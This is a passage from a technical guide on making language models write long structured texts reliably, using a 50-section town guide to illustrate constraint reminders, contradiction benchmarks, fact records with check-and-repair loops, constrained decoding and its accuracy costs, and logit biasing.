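The best time to restate the bus-route rule is when requesting a section that needs it. "Section 35 must name route 12" is a better reminder than "Every fifth section must name a bus route" because the model doesn't have to work out whether the rule applies. The specific wording also replaces a periodic instruction, the kind that models followed least often in LongGenBench, with an instruction for one section.

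Suppose that a program requests one section at a time and sends the whole conversation with each request. The prompt has 200 tokens, each section has 250 and a reminder of one rule has 20. Without reminders, the model reads about 316,000 tokens over the 50 requests, because it reads the early sections again each time. A reminder that stays in the conversation adds to every later request as well:

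| Reminder | Tokens added to the conversation | Extra tokens read over 50 requests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus-route rule, before every fifth section | 200 | 4,700 | 1.5% |
| Bus-route rule, before every section after the first | 980 | 24,500 | 8% |
| Whole prompt, before every section after the first | 9,800 | 245,000 | 77% |

The program can avoid most of this overhead by deleting each reminder once the model has written the section. The model then reads only 200 extra tokens for the first option and 9,800 for the last. Deletion also prevents an old message about route 12 from influencing section 36.

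Starting a fresh context for every section reduces the number of tokens further. If each request contains the prompt, a 100-token record of facts and the previous section, the model processes about 27,000 tokens in total. But its context leaves out most of the guide, so it may describe the same church twice or contradict a detail missing from the record.

If the model writes the whole guide in one answer, the publisher can't insert a reminder partway through. Instead, the JSON format can require a "bus_route" field before the text of every section, left empty when no route is due. The model then has to decide whether a route is due just before it writes each of the 50 sections, which adds a few hundred tokens in total.

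### When the model already knows the rule

A reminder helps little if the model can already state the rule and breaks it for another reason. When Kruthof had models restate their brief during DriftBench conversations, Llama 3.3 70B's violation rate barely changed. If the model leaves out the bus route because it was asked for shorter sections, the publisher needs to settle the conflict, for example by writing "Name the route even if the section becomes longer, up to 200 words."

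Reminders also do little for a task that the model cannot do reliably. A model that misjudges the length of its sections will not count better after reading the limit again. A program can count the words and return the section with the exact error, such as "This section has 223 words; remove at least 23." The publisher can test whether a reminder helps by generating section 35 several times with and without it. If the failure rate stays the same and the model can state the rule when asked, more repetition will probably only use up tokens.

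## Preventing contradictions with plans, fact records and repair

A reminder can repeat only what the user knew in advance. The prompt for the town guide can assign the bus routes, but it can't list the facts that the model will settle while writing, such as which bank of the river the market is on. Once the model has put the market on the west bank in section 8, every later section has to match. Keeping such facts consistent requires a record that is updated as the model writes.

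### How often long texts contradict themselves

The most detailed measurements come from fiction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, about the length of the town guide. They call the test ConStory-Bench. A judge model, o4-mini, searched each story for contradictions in five categories:

| Category | Example from the paper |
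|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | A box labelled 1983 holds books that someone gave away in the late 1970s |
| Characterisation | A narrator has been hitchhiking for ten years, then for six |
| World and setting | A woman in Victorian London sends a text message |
| Facts and details | A character's blue eyes become emerald |
| Narrative and style | The narrator switches from third to first person within a paragraph |

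A longer story has more room for errors, so the score is a density, the average number of errors per 10,000 words:

$$\text{CED} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i}{w_i/10{,}000}$$

CED stands for consistency error density, $e_i$ is the number of errors in story $i$, $w_i$ is its length in words, and $N$ is the number of stories. GPT-5 had the lowest density, at 0.113, or about one detected error in every 11 stories. The weakest models scored above 3. For most models, errors in factual details and timelines were the most common. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

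Error density depends on story length as well as the number of errors. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories had 1,241 words and GPT-5's had 9,050, so GPT-4o's density was higher, at 0.711.

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length, with a correlation of 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linear growth suggests that each new passage carries a fairly constant risk of error. If every pair of statements were equally likely to clash, doubling the length would roughly quadruple the errors. However, growth may also look linear because the judge misses more errors in longer stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) therefore scores very long stories over a window close to the length ConStory-Bench was designed for.

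Many contradictions lie far from the fact they contradict. The average distance was 31% of the story for geography and 30% for dates and seasons, which would be about 15 sections of the guide. Two random points in a text are a third of its length apart on average, so these errors are only slightly closer to the original fact than they would be by chance. Comparing each section only with the one before it would miss many of them. Confusions of narrative perspective had an average distance of 4.7%, so a check of nearby sections can catch most of those.

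Li, Guo and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one token is certain and 1 bit if two tokens are equally likely. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, an increase of 19%. For Qwen3-30B, the increase was 12%. The paper recommends a check wherever entropy rises above a threshold, but these averages don't show how well that would work. Names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right, so it would be fairer to compare errors with correct statements of the same kind. Errors are also rare enough that most passages above a threshold would probably be correct.

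### Writing from a plan and a record

For the town guide, a program could run the following procedure:

1. **Plan:** have the model write an outline that gives each section its subject, its length and any constraint due there.
2. **Write:** request one section at a time, with only the constraints that apply to it and the recorded facts that it may need.
3. **Check:** count the words and search for the bus route with a program, and have a judge model compare the section with the record.
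4. **Repair:** have the model rewrite the sentences that failed, then repeat every check on the section.
5. **Record:** add the section's new facts once it has passed.

Partway through the guide, the record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding year | 1286 | Prompt | Fixed |
| Railway opened | 1852 | Section 12 | Fixed |
| Market | West bank until 1931, then east bank | Sections 8 and 21 | Changes with the date |
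| Bus route in section 35 | 12 | Plan | Fixed |

The market's location needs a date in the record because a fact can change without causing a contradiction. If the record listed only "west bank", the checker would reject a correct sentence about where the market is today.

Checking each section against the record also takes only 50 comparisons, while checking every pair of sections in the finished guide would take 1,225. Repairing a section before starting the next keeps its errors out of the context, where they could lead to more errors of the same kind. But if the model enters a mistake in the record, such as 1268 as the founding year, every later section may repeat it. The publisher should therefore enter the facts it already knows and prevent the model from changing them.

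### From outlines to checked facts

Early systems differed mainly in how much they planned. As Wang, Hu and colleagues describe in *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024), Re3 (2022) divided the work into planning, drafting, rewriting and editing, and DOC (2023) made the outline more detailed. RecurrentGPT (2023) worked without a full outline, carried its memory forward as ordinary text, and let a person guide the next step. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed outline cannot adapt to what the model writes, and that a story without an outline may lack an overall shape.

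*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces AgentWrite, a system for producing training data that uses a plan mainly to control length. AgentWrite first has a model divide the task into paragraphs of 200 to 1,000 words, each with a main point and a word count. It then requests the paragraphs in order, and each request includes the original instruction, the whole plan and all the text so far.

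On tasks of 4,000 to 20,000 words, GPT-4o scored 5.6 out of 100 for length on its own and 86.8 with AgentWrite. A text scores zero if it has a third of the requested words or fewer. The average quality score over all tasks hardly changed (91.8 alone and 91.6 with AgentWrite), though GPT-4o judged its own work. When the model wrote the paragraphs in parallel, without seeing the others, coherence fell by 6%. Bai and colleagues did not count contradictions, but they noticed that the texts sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs.

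Wang and colleagues' DOME combines a flexible outline with a record of facts. The model first writes a rough outline in five parts, from exposition to resolution. It expands each part into three detailed points only after writing the parts before it, so that the details can fit the story so far. After each passage, the model extracts facts as entries with a subject, action, object and chapter. Before the next passage, the system retrieves entries about the same people and things. The model scores these entries for relevance, and only the most relevant go into the prompt.

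In 20 stories by Qwen1.5-72B, 0.56% of the entries conflicted with other entries, compared with 4.52% without the record. This comparison favours the record, because the version without it could look back over only two rounds of conversation. Replacing the flexible outline with a fixed storyline had little effect on conflicts (0.65%) but shortened the stories from 7,114 words to 1,472. The plan in DOME, like the one in AgentWrite, therefore mainly helped the model write enough. A 7,000-word story took about 200 model calls and four hours.

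*SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit stages for planning and refinement. The plan is a list of paragraphs, each with a fixed word count, according to *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026).

DOME stores whatever the model has written, right or wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, instead check each scene before its facts enter the record. ConWriter keeps two kinds of memory. A static one holds the premise, the rules of the story's world, the characters' attributes and the style. A dynamic one holds events, relationships, times, the current state of each character or object, and matters still to be resolved. For each scene, the system derives three lists from this memory:

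- **Preconditions:** what must already be true before the scene.
- **Postconditions:** what the scene must make true.
- **Forbidden changes:** what the scene must not alter.

For section 35 of the guide, a precondition could be that the market has moved to the east bank, a postcondition could be that the text names route 12, and a forbidden change could be giving any founding year other than 1286. The model writes a draft, and the system checks it against the lists and looks for other contradictions. The system also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, using token probabilities where the provider supplies them. It checks a draft more closely when uncertainty is high, but does not count uncertainty as an error.

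If a draft fails, the model rewrites only the sentences that conflict, and the system checks the scene again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system leaves the scene out of both the story and the record. A town guide can't omit section 35, so the publisher would need another fallback, such as a fresh draft or a human editor.

### Whether the extra steps pay

On ConStory-Bench, the elaborate systems made more errors than some strong models did on their own. SuperWriter made 0.674 errors per 10,000 words and DOME 1.033, compared with 0.520 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.113 for GPT-5. But *Lost in Stories* doesn't state which models SuperWriter and DOME ran on. Wang and colleagues originally used Qwen1.5-72B for DOME, a much older model than GPT-5, and SuperWriter's own trained model has only 7 billion parameters. A system could greatly reduce a weak model's errors and still leave more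 than a strong model makes. Measuring a system's effect requires testing the same model with and without it.

Song ran seven methods on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that a single plain request did about as well as most of them. It scored 6.07 and 6.70 on two ten-point scales for writing quality. SuperWriter scored 6.50 and 6.61, and the other three outline-based systems scored between 5.57 and 6.19. This is weak evidence against planning because each average comes from nine texts, the model judged its own output, and Song had changed several systems, for example by switching off SuperWriter's refinement stage. The scores also measure general quality rather than contradictions.

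ConWriter's own evaluation is more direct. Li, Yang and colleagues took 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench, set minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words, and ran three models in three ways. The table shows errors per 10,000 words:

| Minimum length | Model | Direct | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.166 | 0.855 | 0.035 |
| 3,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.066 | 0.697 | 0.134 |
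| 3,000 | GPT-5.4-nano | 0 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 6,000 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.411 | 0.471 | 0.073 |
| 6,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.642 | 0.357 | 0.297 |
| 6,000 | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.253 | 0.152 | 0.055 |
| 12,000 | Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.163 |
| 12,000 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.326 |
| 12,000 | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.032 |

ConWriter had a lower density than direct writing in eight of nine comparisons and tied at zero in the ninth. DOME had a lower density than direct writing in five and a higher density in four. The DOME used here may have been a light version, since it made 16 to 32 calls per story in a test of costs, compared with about 200 in the original.

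The percentages look more impressive than the error counts behind them. For Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, the paper reports a 79% reduction in error density. The densities for each group of five stories imply about one error for direct writing and one for ConWriter. ConWriter's error occurred in a story of about 14,000 words and the other in a story of about 3,000, so the whole reduction comes from dividing by a larger word count.

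Other results reflect a real difference in the number of errors. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, where all three methods produced stories of similar length, the densities work out to about 16 errors in 20 stories for direct writing, 18 for DOME and 8 for ConWriter. If direct writing and ConWriter were equally error-prone and errors were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The recurrence of ConWriter's advantage across models and lengths is stronger evidence than any single row.

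Li, Yang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words. Without the dynamic record, the density rose from 0.134 to 0.750. With the record but without the structured checks, it was 0.684, which suggests that storing facts does little unless something compares new text with them. That could also explain DOME's mixed results. Removing the uncertainty estimate raised the density to 0.546. But the reduced versions wrote stories about twice as long as the full system's, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the missing part.

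The checks use many tokens. In a test with five prompts and stories of roughly 15,000 to 19,000 words, ConWriter used 3 times as many tokens as direct writing with Qwen3.5-Plus, 8 times as many with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano also had the least room for improvement, because it made few errors to begin with.

Repair can fail even with a stronger model. GPT-5 completed the 3,000-word stories with ConWriter, but the process did not reliably finish at 6,000 or 12,000 words. When the checker reported many violations, GPT-5 sometimes failed to correct them, or corrected them and then missed the required length. The same could happen in the guide if correcting a sentence about the market pushes a section past 200 words, so step 4 of the procedure repeats every check, not just the one that failed.

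### A record or the whole text

The guide fits easily into a current model's context window, so a publisher could give the model all the earlier sections and skip the record. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares the two approaches for long-form writing, with three complete runs of each method:

| What the model could consult | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| NarraWorld, the paper's own memory system | 90.24 |
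| StructMem | 86.92 |
| Full text | 85.03 |
| Mem0 | 80.18 |
| Graphiti | 79.10 |
| Hindsight | 74.91 |
| AriGraph | 73.03 |
| No memory, only the surrounding framework | 69.61 |

Every memory system beat having no memory, but only two of the six beat using the full text, and one of those was the paper's own. A poor record can leave out what a later section needs. StructMem's lead over the full text is also small compared with the differences between runs of the same method, which reached 3.34 points for StructMem.

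A program can also use both a record and the earlier text. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, the model writes each chapter from a fixed outline and a record of the current state, but it can also search earlier chapters, reread them and correct errors. At the guide's length, it is probably simplest to give the writer the full text, which includes details that nobody thought to record, and to give the checker a short list of facts to compare.

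### What repair leaves behind

A program can repair only the contradictions it finds. ConStory-Checker, the judge used in ConStory-Bench, extracts suspicious passages for each category of error, compares them in pairs, records the quotations and the reason for each contradiction, and writes a report giving their positions in the text.

To test it, Li, Guo and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them, or 55%. It found 62.5% of the factual errors but only 35% of those in narrative and style. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, 17.1% according to the paper's text and 13.9% according to its table of averages. Each read all 200 stories within two days, at a dollar per story, so their result is weak evidence of what a careful editor would catch.

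Of the 622 errors the checker reported, 550 had been planted, a precision of 88%. Some of the other 72 may also be real errors, because the stories may have contained contradictions that nobody planted. But some of the checker's reports look doubtful. In one of the paper's examples of a successful detection, an opera house is a forgotten ruin in one passage and full of people in another. The crowded night could have taken place before the building fell into ruin.

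Missed errors limit what repair can achieve. Suppose a guide contains $N_0$ contradictions, the checker finds each with probability $r$, and the model repairs every one it finds without causing new ones. If each pass misses errors independently of earlier passes, the expected number left after $k$ passes is

$$N_k = N_0(1-r)^k$$

With ten contradictions and $r = 0.55$, an average of 4.5 remain after one pass and 2.0 after two. Getting the expected number below 0.1 takes six passes. For a publisher who needs a flawless guide, the chance that all ten are gone is about 0.3% after one pass and 10% after two.

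Independence is optimistic, because an error that is hard to spot once is usually hard to spot again. If $m_i$ is the chance that the checker misses error $i$ on any one pass, the expected number left after two passes is

$$\sum_i m_i^2 \;\geq\; \frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{N_0}$$

The two sides are equal only if all errors are equally hard to find. With an average miss rate of 45%, two passes with the same checker are therefore expected to leave between 2.0 and 4.5 errors. The upper limit applies if the checker always finds the same 55% of the errors and never finds the rest, so that a second pass finds nothing new. A different judge or a more specific question may help more than repeating the same check, because it may miss different errors.

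Repairs can also cause new contradictions. If a repair does so with probability $b$, the expected number becomes

$$N_k = N_0(1 - r + rb)^k$$

With $b = 0.1$ (an invented value), 5.1 contradictions remain after one pass and 2.6 after two. Rewriting single sentences should keep $b$ lower than rewriting whole sections does, because unchanged sentences can't introduce new errors.

A judge that has trouble finding an error may still be able to choose the better of two drafts. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave judge models pairs of long texts, each written step by step. One text in each pair followed the instruction's constraints, and the other came from a deliberately altered instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the right one in 87% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Several open models judged best when the instruction stated only about a quarter of the constraints,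 and adding more didn't help or made them worse. For the guide, a program could request two versions of a difficult section and have the judge choose between them, giving it only the constraints and facts that concern that section. Both versions may still contain the same wrong date, because the judge only picks the better one.

The publisher can use a program, rather than a judge, to check facts with a fixed form, such as years. The JSON for each section can include a field that lists every year the section mentions and what happened in it. The program can compare those entries with the record and search the prose for any year missing from the list. If the record has 1286, the program will catch "founded in 1268" every time, provided the model has labelled the year correctly. The judge still has to look for contradictions the program would miss, such as "founded nearly eight centuries ago"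 or a church described on different sides of the river in different sections.

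## Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents some faults, whereas checks and repairs deal with them after the model has written them. As the model generates text, the software that controls sampling sets the probability of any next token that would break a formal rule, such as the syntax of JSON, to zero. This prevents the stray quotation mark that would make the publisher's software reject the whole town guide.

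### From a schema to a token

The user states the rule as a schema, which lists the fields a JSON document must contain, or as a grammar, a more general set of rules for building valid texts. The software then follows these steps:

1. **Compile:** turn the schema or grammar into a state machine, whose current state determines what may come next.
2. **Look up:** find the tokens that the current state allows.
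3. **Block:** set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. **Rescale:** divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. **Sample:** draw a token.
6. **Update:** move the machine to the state that this token leads to, and return to step 2.

Suppose the guide must open with `{"sections":[{"number":1` and the schema allows no spaces. The table shows the first three tokens, with invented probabilities. The feasible mass is the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens.

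| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Feasible mass | Allowed tokens after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `Here` 0.80, `{` 0.006, `{"` 0.004, others 0.19 | 0.01 | `{` 0.60, `{"` 0.40 |
| `{"` | `sections` 0.45, `title` 0.40, `section` 0.05, others 0.10 | 0.50 | `sections` 0.90, `section` 0.10 |
| `{"sections` | `":` 0.85, `"` 0.05, `_list` 0.10 | 0.90 | `":` 0.94, `"` 0.06 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have started with "Here is the town guide". With the mask, the software draws `{"`, then `sections`, then `":`, and the next character must be `[`. Once the model reaches the text of section 1, the mask blocks few tokens, because a JSON string can contain almost anything.

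### Fitting tokens to the grammar

Tokens do not line up with the symbols of a grammar. The token `":` ends a field name and also supplies the colon after it, and the word "sections" may arrive as `section` followed by `s`. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, give a similar example from Python, where `oo(` can finish the name of a function and open its list of arguments. The software therefore has to run each token through the state machine character by character. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines the allowed tokens in state $q$ as

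$$V_{\text{valid}}(q) = \{\, w \in V : \delta^*(q, w) \in Q_{\text{live}} \,\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $\delta^*(q, w)$ is the state the machine reaches after reading all the characters of token $w$, and $Q_{\text{live}}$ contains the states from which a complete valid text is still possible.

Testing every token at every step would be slow, since a vocabulary may contain 128,000 of them. Outlines, Willard and Louf's software library, does the testing in advance and builds an index of the allowed tokens for each state. Finding them during generation then takes a single lookup on average, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

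A complete index is possible only if the number of states is finite. That is true of the guide, whose schema has a fixed depth. But JSON in general can nest lists and objects to any depth, so the software must also keep a stack, a record of which brackets are still open, and the number of possible stacks is unlimited. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) computes in advance whether most tokens are valid, because this depends only on the current position in the grammar. It checks the remaining tokens against the stack during generation. For example, `"}]` closes a string, an object and then a list, so it is valid only if the object is inside a list.

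With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens needed this second kind of check. XGrammar reduced them to 120 by ruling out tokens whose last characters could never come next under the grammar. Together with other optimisations, this cut the time for computing a mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, total time per token rose only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds, which would add about two seconds to an 18,000-token guide. The original XGrammar has to compile every grammar before generation starts. *XGrammar-2* (2026) addresses this limitation for programs that send new grammars while the model is running.

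### What the mask guarantees

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that an output is valid if it finishes with the end-of-sequence token, because the mask allows that token only when the text so far is complete. The proof does not cover outputs that hit a length limit. The sampling procedure that Willard and Louf describe stops after a set number of tokens, even if the text is incomplete. If the model is still writing section 48 at that point, the file will lack its closing brackets. The publisher should therefore check why each output stopped.

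When Dong, Ruan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for JSON that followed a schema, the mask raised the share of outputs with the right form from 62% to 100%. Without it, outputs often failed because the model added explanations or used the wrong type of value.

Output in a valid format can still be false. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth and allowed only "19" followed by two digits. It produced 1952, although he was born in 1928. The mask can also replace a formatting error with one that is harder to notice. JSON requires a backslash before any quotation mark inside a string. If the model omits it when quoting the sign "Mind your head", the state machine treats the first quotation mark as the end of the section's text, so the file remains valid but the section stops in the middle of a sentence.

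A detailed schema can enforce some of the guide's other requirements. It can require exactly 50 sections, number them, and fix the `bus_route` field of section 35 at "12", but the model could still leave the route out of the prose. A pattern can even force a section to end at 200 words, though that too might cut off a sentence.

Blocking improves accuracy when the model's typical mistake is to invent something not on a known list. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, using code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes the addresses, methods and arguments it accepts. Blocking everything else reduced illegal addresses, methods and arguments to zero. It also raised the average share of correct requests by 209% when the model had to write the whole request and by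 143% when the prompt already supplied the address. Putting the relevant documentation in the prompt instead raised the share by 113% when the model wrote the whole request, but lowered it by 3% when the address was supplied, because the models began to add arguments that the task did not need. For the guide, a schema that lists the town's real bus routes would prevent the model from inventing one.

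### The cost of a low feasible mass

Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for token $x$ at one step, and let $A$ be the set of allowed tokens. The feasible mass is

$$\alpha = \sum_{x \in A} p(x)$$

and after rescaling, each allowed token has the probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha}$$

The ratio between any two allowed tokens stays the same, but the distribution as a whole has moved. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift, shows how far:

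$$\sum_{x \in A} q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_{x \in A} q(x) \ln \frac{1}{\alpha} = \ln \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The cost is zero if the model would have chosen an allowed token anyway, and it grows as the feasible mass shrinks. Costs add up over the steps of an output. For the opening of the guide, with feasible masses of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, the total is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.01} + \ln\frac{1}{0.5} + \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 4.61 + 0.69 + 0.11 \approx 5.4 \text{ nats}$$

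A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. A total of 5.4 nats means the software is about 222 times as likely to write this opening as the model would be without the mask. Most of that total comes from the first token.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call this sum the projection tax in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* and use it to limit how much the mask can affect output quality. If quality scores range from 0 to 1 and the sum is $D$ nats, the mask can change the average score by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 5.4 nats, that limit is about 1.6, but the score can't change by more than 1 anyway. The limit is only informative when $D$ is below 2 nats, and the opening bracket alone adds more than that. A large $D$ isn't necessarily harmful, since replacing "Here" with a bracket changes no fact about the town. The risk is that the model must continue from text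 it would rarely have written itself.

The mask checks whether a valid ending is possible, but not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a pattern bans "you" and "your" as whole words. After "From the station," the mask still allows the token "you", because it could become "young". If the software draws that token, the mask then blocks the space the model would normally write next, and the guide reads "From the station, young". Banning the "you" token outright avoids this problem if "young" has its own token.

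Alpay and Senturk give a small example in which only two texts are valid, "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, and the mask allows both. Without the mask, the model would stop after an initial "a" 10% of the time, but would write the required "a" after "b" only 1% of the time. About 6% of the valid texts generated without the mask would therefore be "ba", compared with 40% with the mask. Weighting several samples can correct this distortion but takes more computation.

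### Does blocking make answers worse?

The dispute over accuracy began in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which Tam, Wu and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku with progressively stricter formats. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks, while JSON often helped with classification, where the answer must come from a short list. One cause of the lower scores was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words in JSON format, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help.

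In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt (2024), writing for .txt, a company that develops structured generation tools, pointed out that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt told the model that it "must use the tool" without mentioning JSON or the names of the fields. The free-text answers also had an advantage because a second language model extracted the final answer from them. In one set of results, a simple search pattern found a correct answer in 35% of the responses, while the second model found one in 57%. When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, the masked answers scored slightly higher on all of them.

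Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed Kurt's conclusion for Llama 3 8B but obtained a different result for GPT-4o mini. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the mask:

| Task | Kurt, Llama 3 8B | Castillo, GPT-4o mini, no examples | Castillo, GPT-4o mini, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.2 / 77.8 | 94.3 / 93.5 | 93.9 / 93.0 |
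| Joining last letters | 73.3 / 77.3 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 92.0 / 93.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 40.7 / 44.4 | 95.1 / 89.8 | 92.7 / 65.9 |

The mask may not have caused the drop from 92.7% to 65.9%, because Castillo compared free text with masked JSON, which changed the format as well. Two other ways of requesting JSON, which Castillo distinguishes from constrained decoding, scored 69.5% and 62.6% on the same task.

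Reddy and colleagues separated the two effects. They gave six models the maths problems of the MATH500 benchmark with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that described the JSON format, and then with the second prompt and a mask. The last column shows their own method, which writes a draft first:

| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt | Format in prompt | Format in prompt, with mask | Draft, then mask |
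|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8 billion | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Unequal prompts cannot explain the second drop, and neither can the order of the fields, because the schema already put the solution steps before the answer. These results are the strongest evidence that a mask can reduce accuracy, but they may overstate the effect on prose. MATH500 solutions use a lot of notation such as `\sqrt`, and JSON does not allow a single backslash before an "s", so the mask also restricts what the model can write inside the strings.

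### Writing freely first

The method in the last column is Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding (DCCD). The model first writes a draft without the mask, then reads the prompt and draft together and writes the final version under the mask. The allowed tokens are the same, but the model gives them more probability because the draft already contains the content and only the formatting remains. The program can also produce several drafts and keep the final version with the highest feasible mass during generation.

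On GSM8K, DCCD raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. Drafting also gives a model a second chance to solve the problem, which could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it. When Reddy and colleagues let the models answer 13 times under the mask and took the most common answer, the models averaged 73%, compared with 78% for a single draft followed by a masked version.

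Even with the draft, accuracy on MATH500 stayed 4 to 19 points below that of the plain prompt. The models tested were small and date from 2024. A current model that has learned to produce JSON should have a much higher feasible mass at the opening bracket, and any reasoning it writes before the masked answer already serves as a draft.

A publisher who requests the guide one section at a time can get a valid JSON file more simply, without a mask. The model writes each section as ordinary text, and a program puts that text into the JSON, adding the brackets, field names and backslashes.

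### Training the model to fit the grammar

A draft adds work to every request. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, instead train the model once, so that it gives more probability to good outputs that the grammar allows. For each input, the model writes three answers under the mask, and a search for likely outputs supplies a fourth. An unchanged copy of the model then scores each answer in two ways, without the mask:

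- **Direct reward:** how probable the answer is, given the input.
- **Reverse reward:** how probable the input is, given the answer.

The reverse reward penalises vague answers that would fit many inputs. Training raises the probability of answers that score better than the others in their group. It does not require correct answers written by people.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. GrammarRL scored an average of 9.8 points higher than choosing the most likely allowed token at each step. The largest gain was 22.8 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Both rewards were necessary for consistent gains. With the reverse reward alone, the largest model's score for finding names fell from 75.2 to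 59.7.

After training, generation takes no more computation than ordinary masked decoding. However, the untrained model did better at finding names, at all three sizes, when it used beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and continues the most probable ones. Changing the grammar also requires retraining, so the method suits a publisher with thousands of documents in one fixed format better than one with a single guide. The tests used short outputs, so the method's effect on long documents is unknown.

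### Raising and lowering token scores

Software can also make a token more or less likely without forcing a choice. Before a model's scores become probabilities, the software adds a number $\beta$ to the score of a chosen token. If the token had probability $p$, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{p\,e^{\beta} + 1 - p}$$

A token's probability rises from 0.1% to about 13% with $\beta = 5$ and to about 96% with $\beta = 10$. A negative $\beta$ lowers the probability, and a $\beta$ of minus infinity blocks the token.

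He and colleagues use such changes in GLoBo, a method against the early stopping and skipped sections that they had found with VOLTBench. They had noticed that a model's attention to the instructions peaked at the start of each new section. In one failed run, it fell almost to zero after about 1,500 tokens and the model began to repeat itself. This is a correlation from individual runs, but it suggested that the start of a section is a good place to intervene. GLoBo makes three changes:

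- **Next heading:** once a section has reached its target length, the software waits for a full stop or a line break and then raises the scores of the next section's heading. If no pause comes within a set margin, such as 100 tokens, it raises them anyway.
- **End of the output:** it blocks the end-of-sequence token until the last section.
- **Closing remarks:** it blocks phrases such as "I hope these", which often come just before a model stops.

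On the 100-section task, Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo wrote 15,651 words on average, 148% more than LongWriter-8B's 6,320. Its length variation (LVC) was 14.0%, 69% lower than LongWriter-8B's 45.4%. The paper's abstract presents the 148% and 69% figures as improvements over the base model, but they match the comparison with LongWriter-8B. Without GLoBo, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 445 words with a variation of 17.0%, so GLoBo made the text about 35 times longer and reduced the variation by less than a fifth. A judge model gave the stories the same average quality score, 86.7%, with and without GLoBo. GLoBo slowed generation by about 11%.

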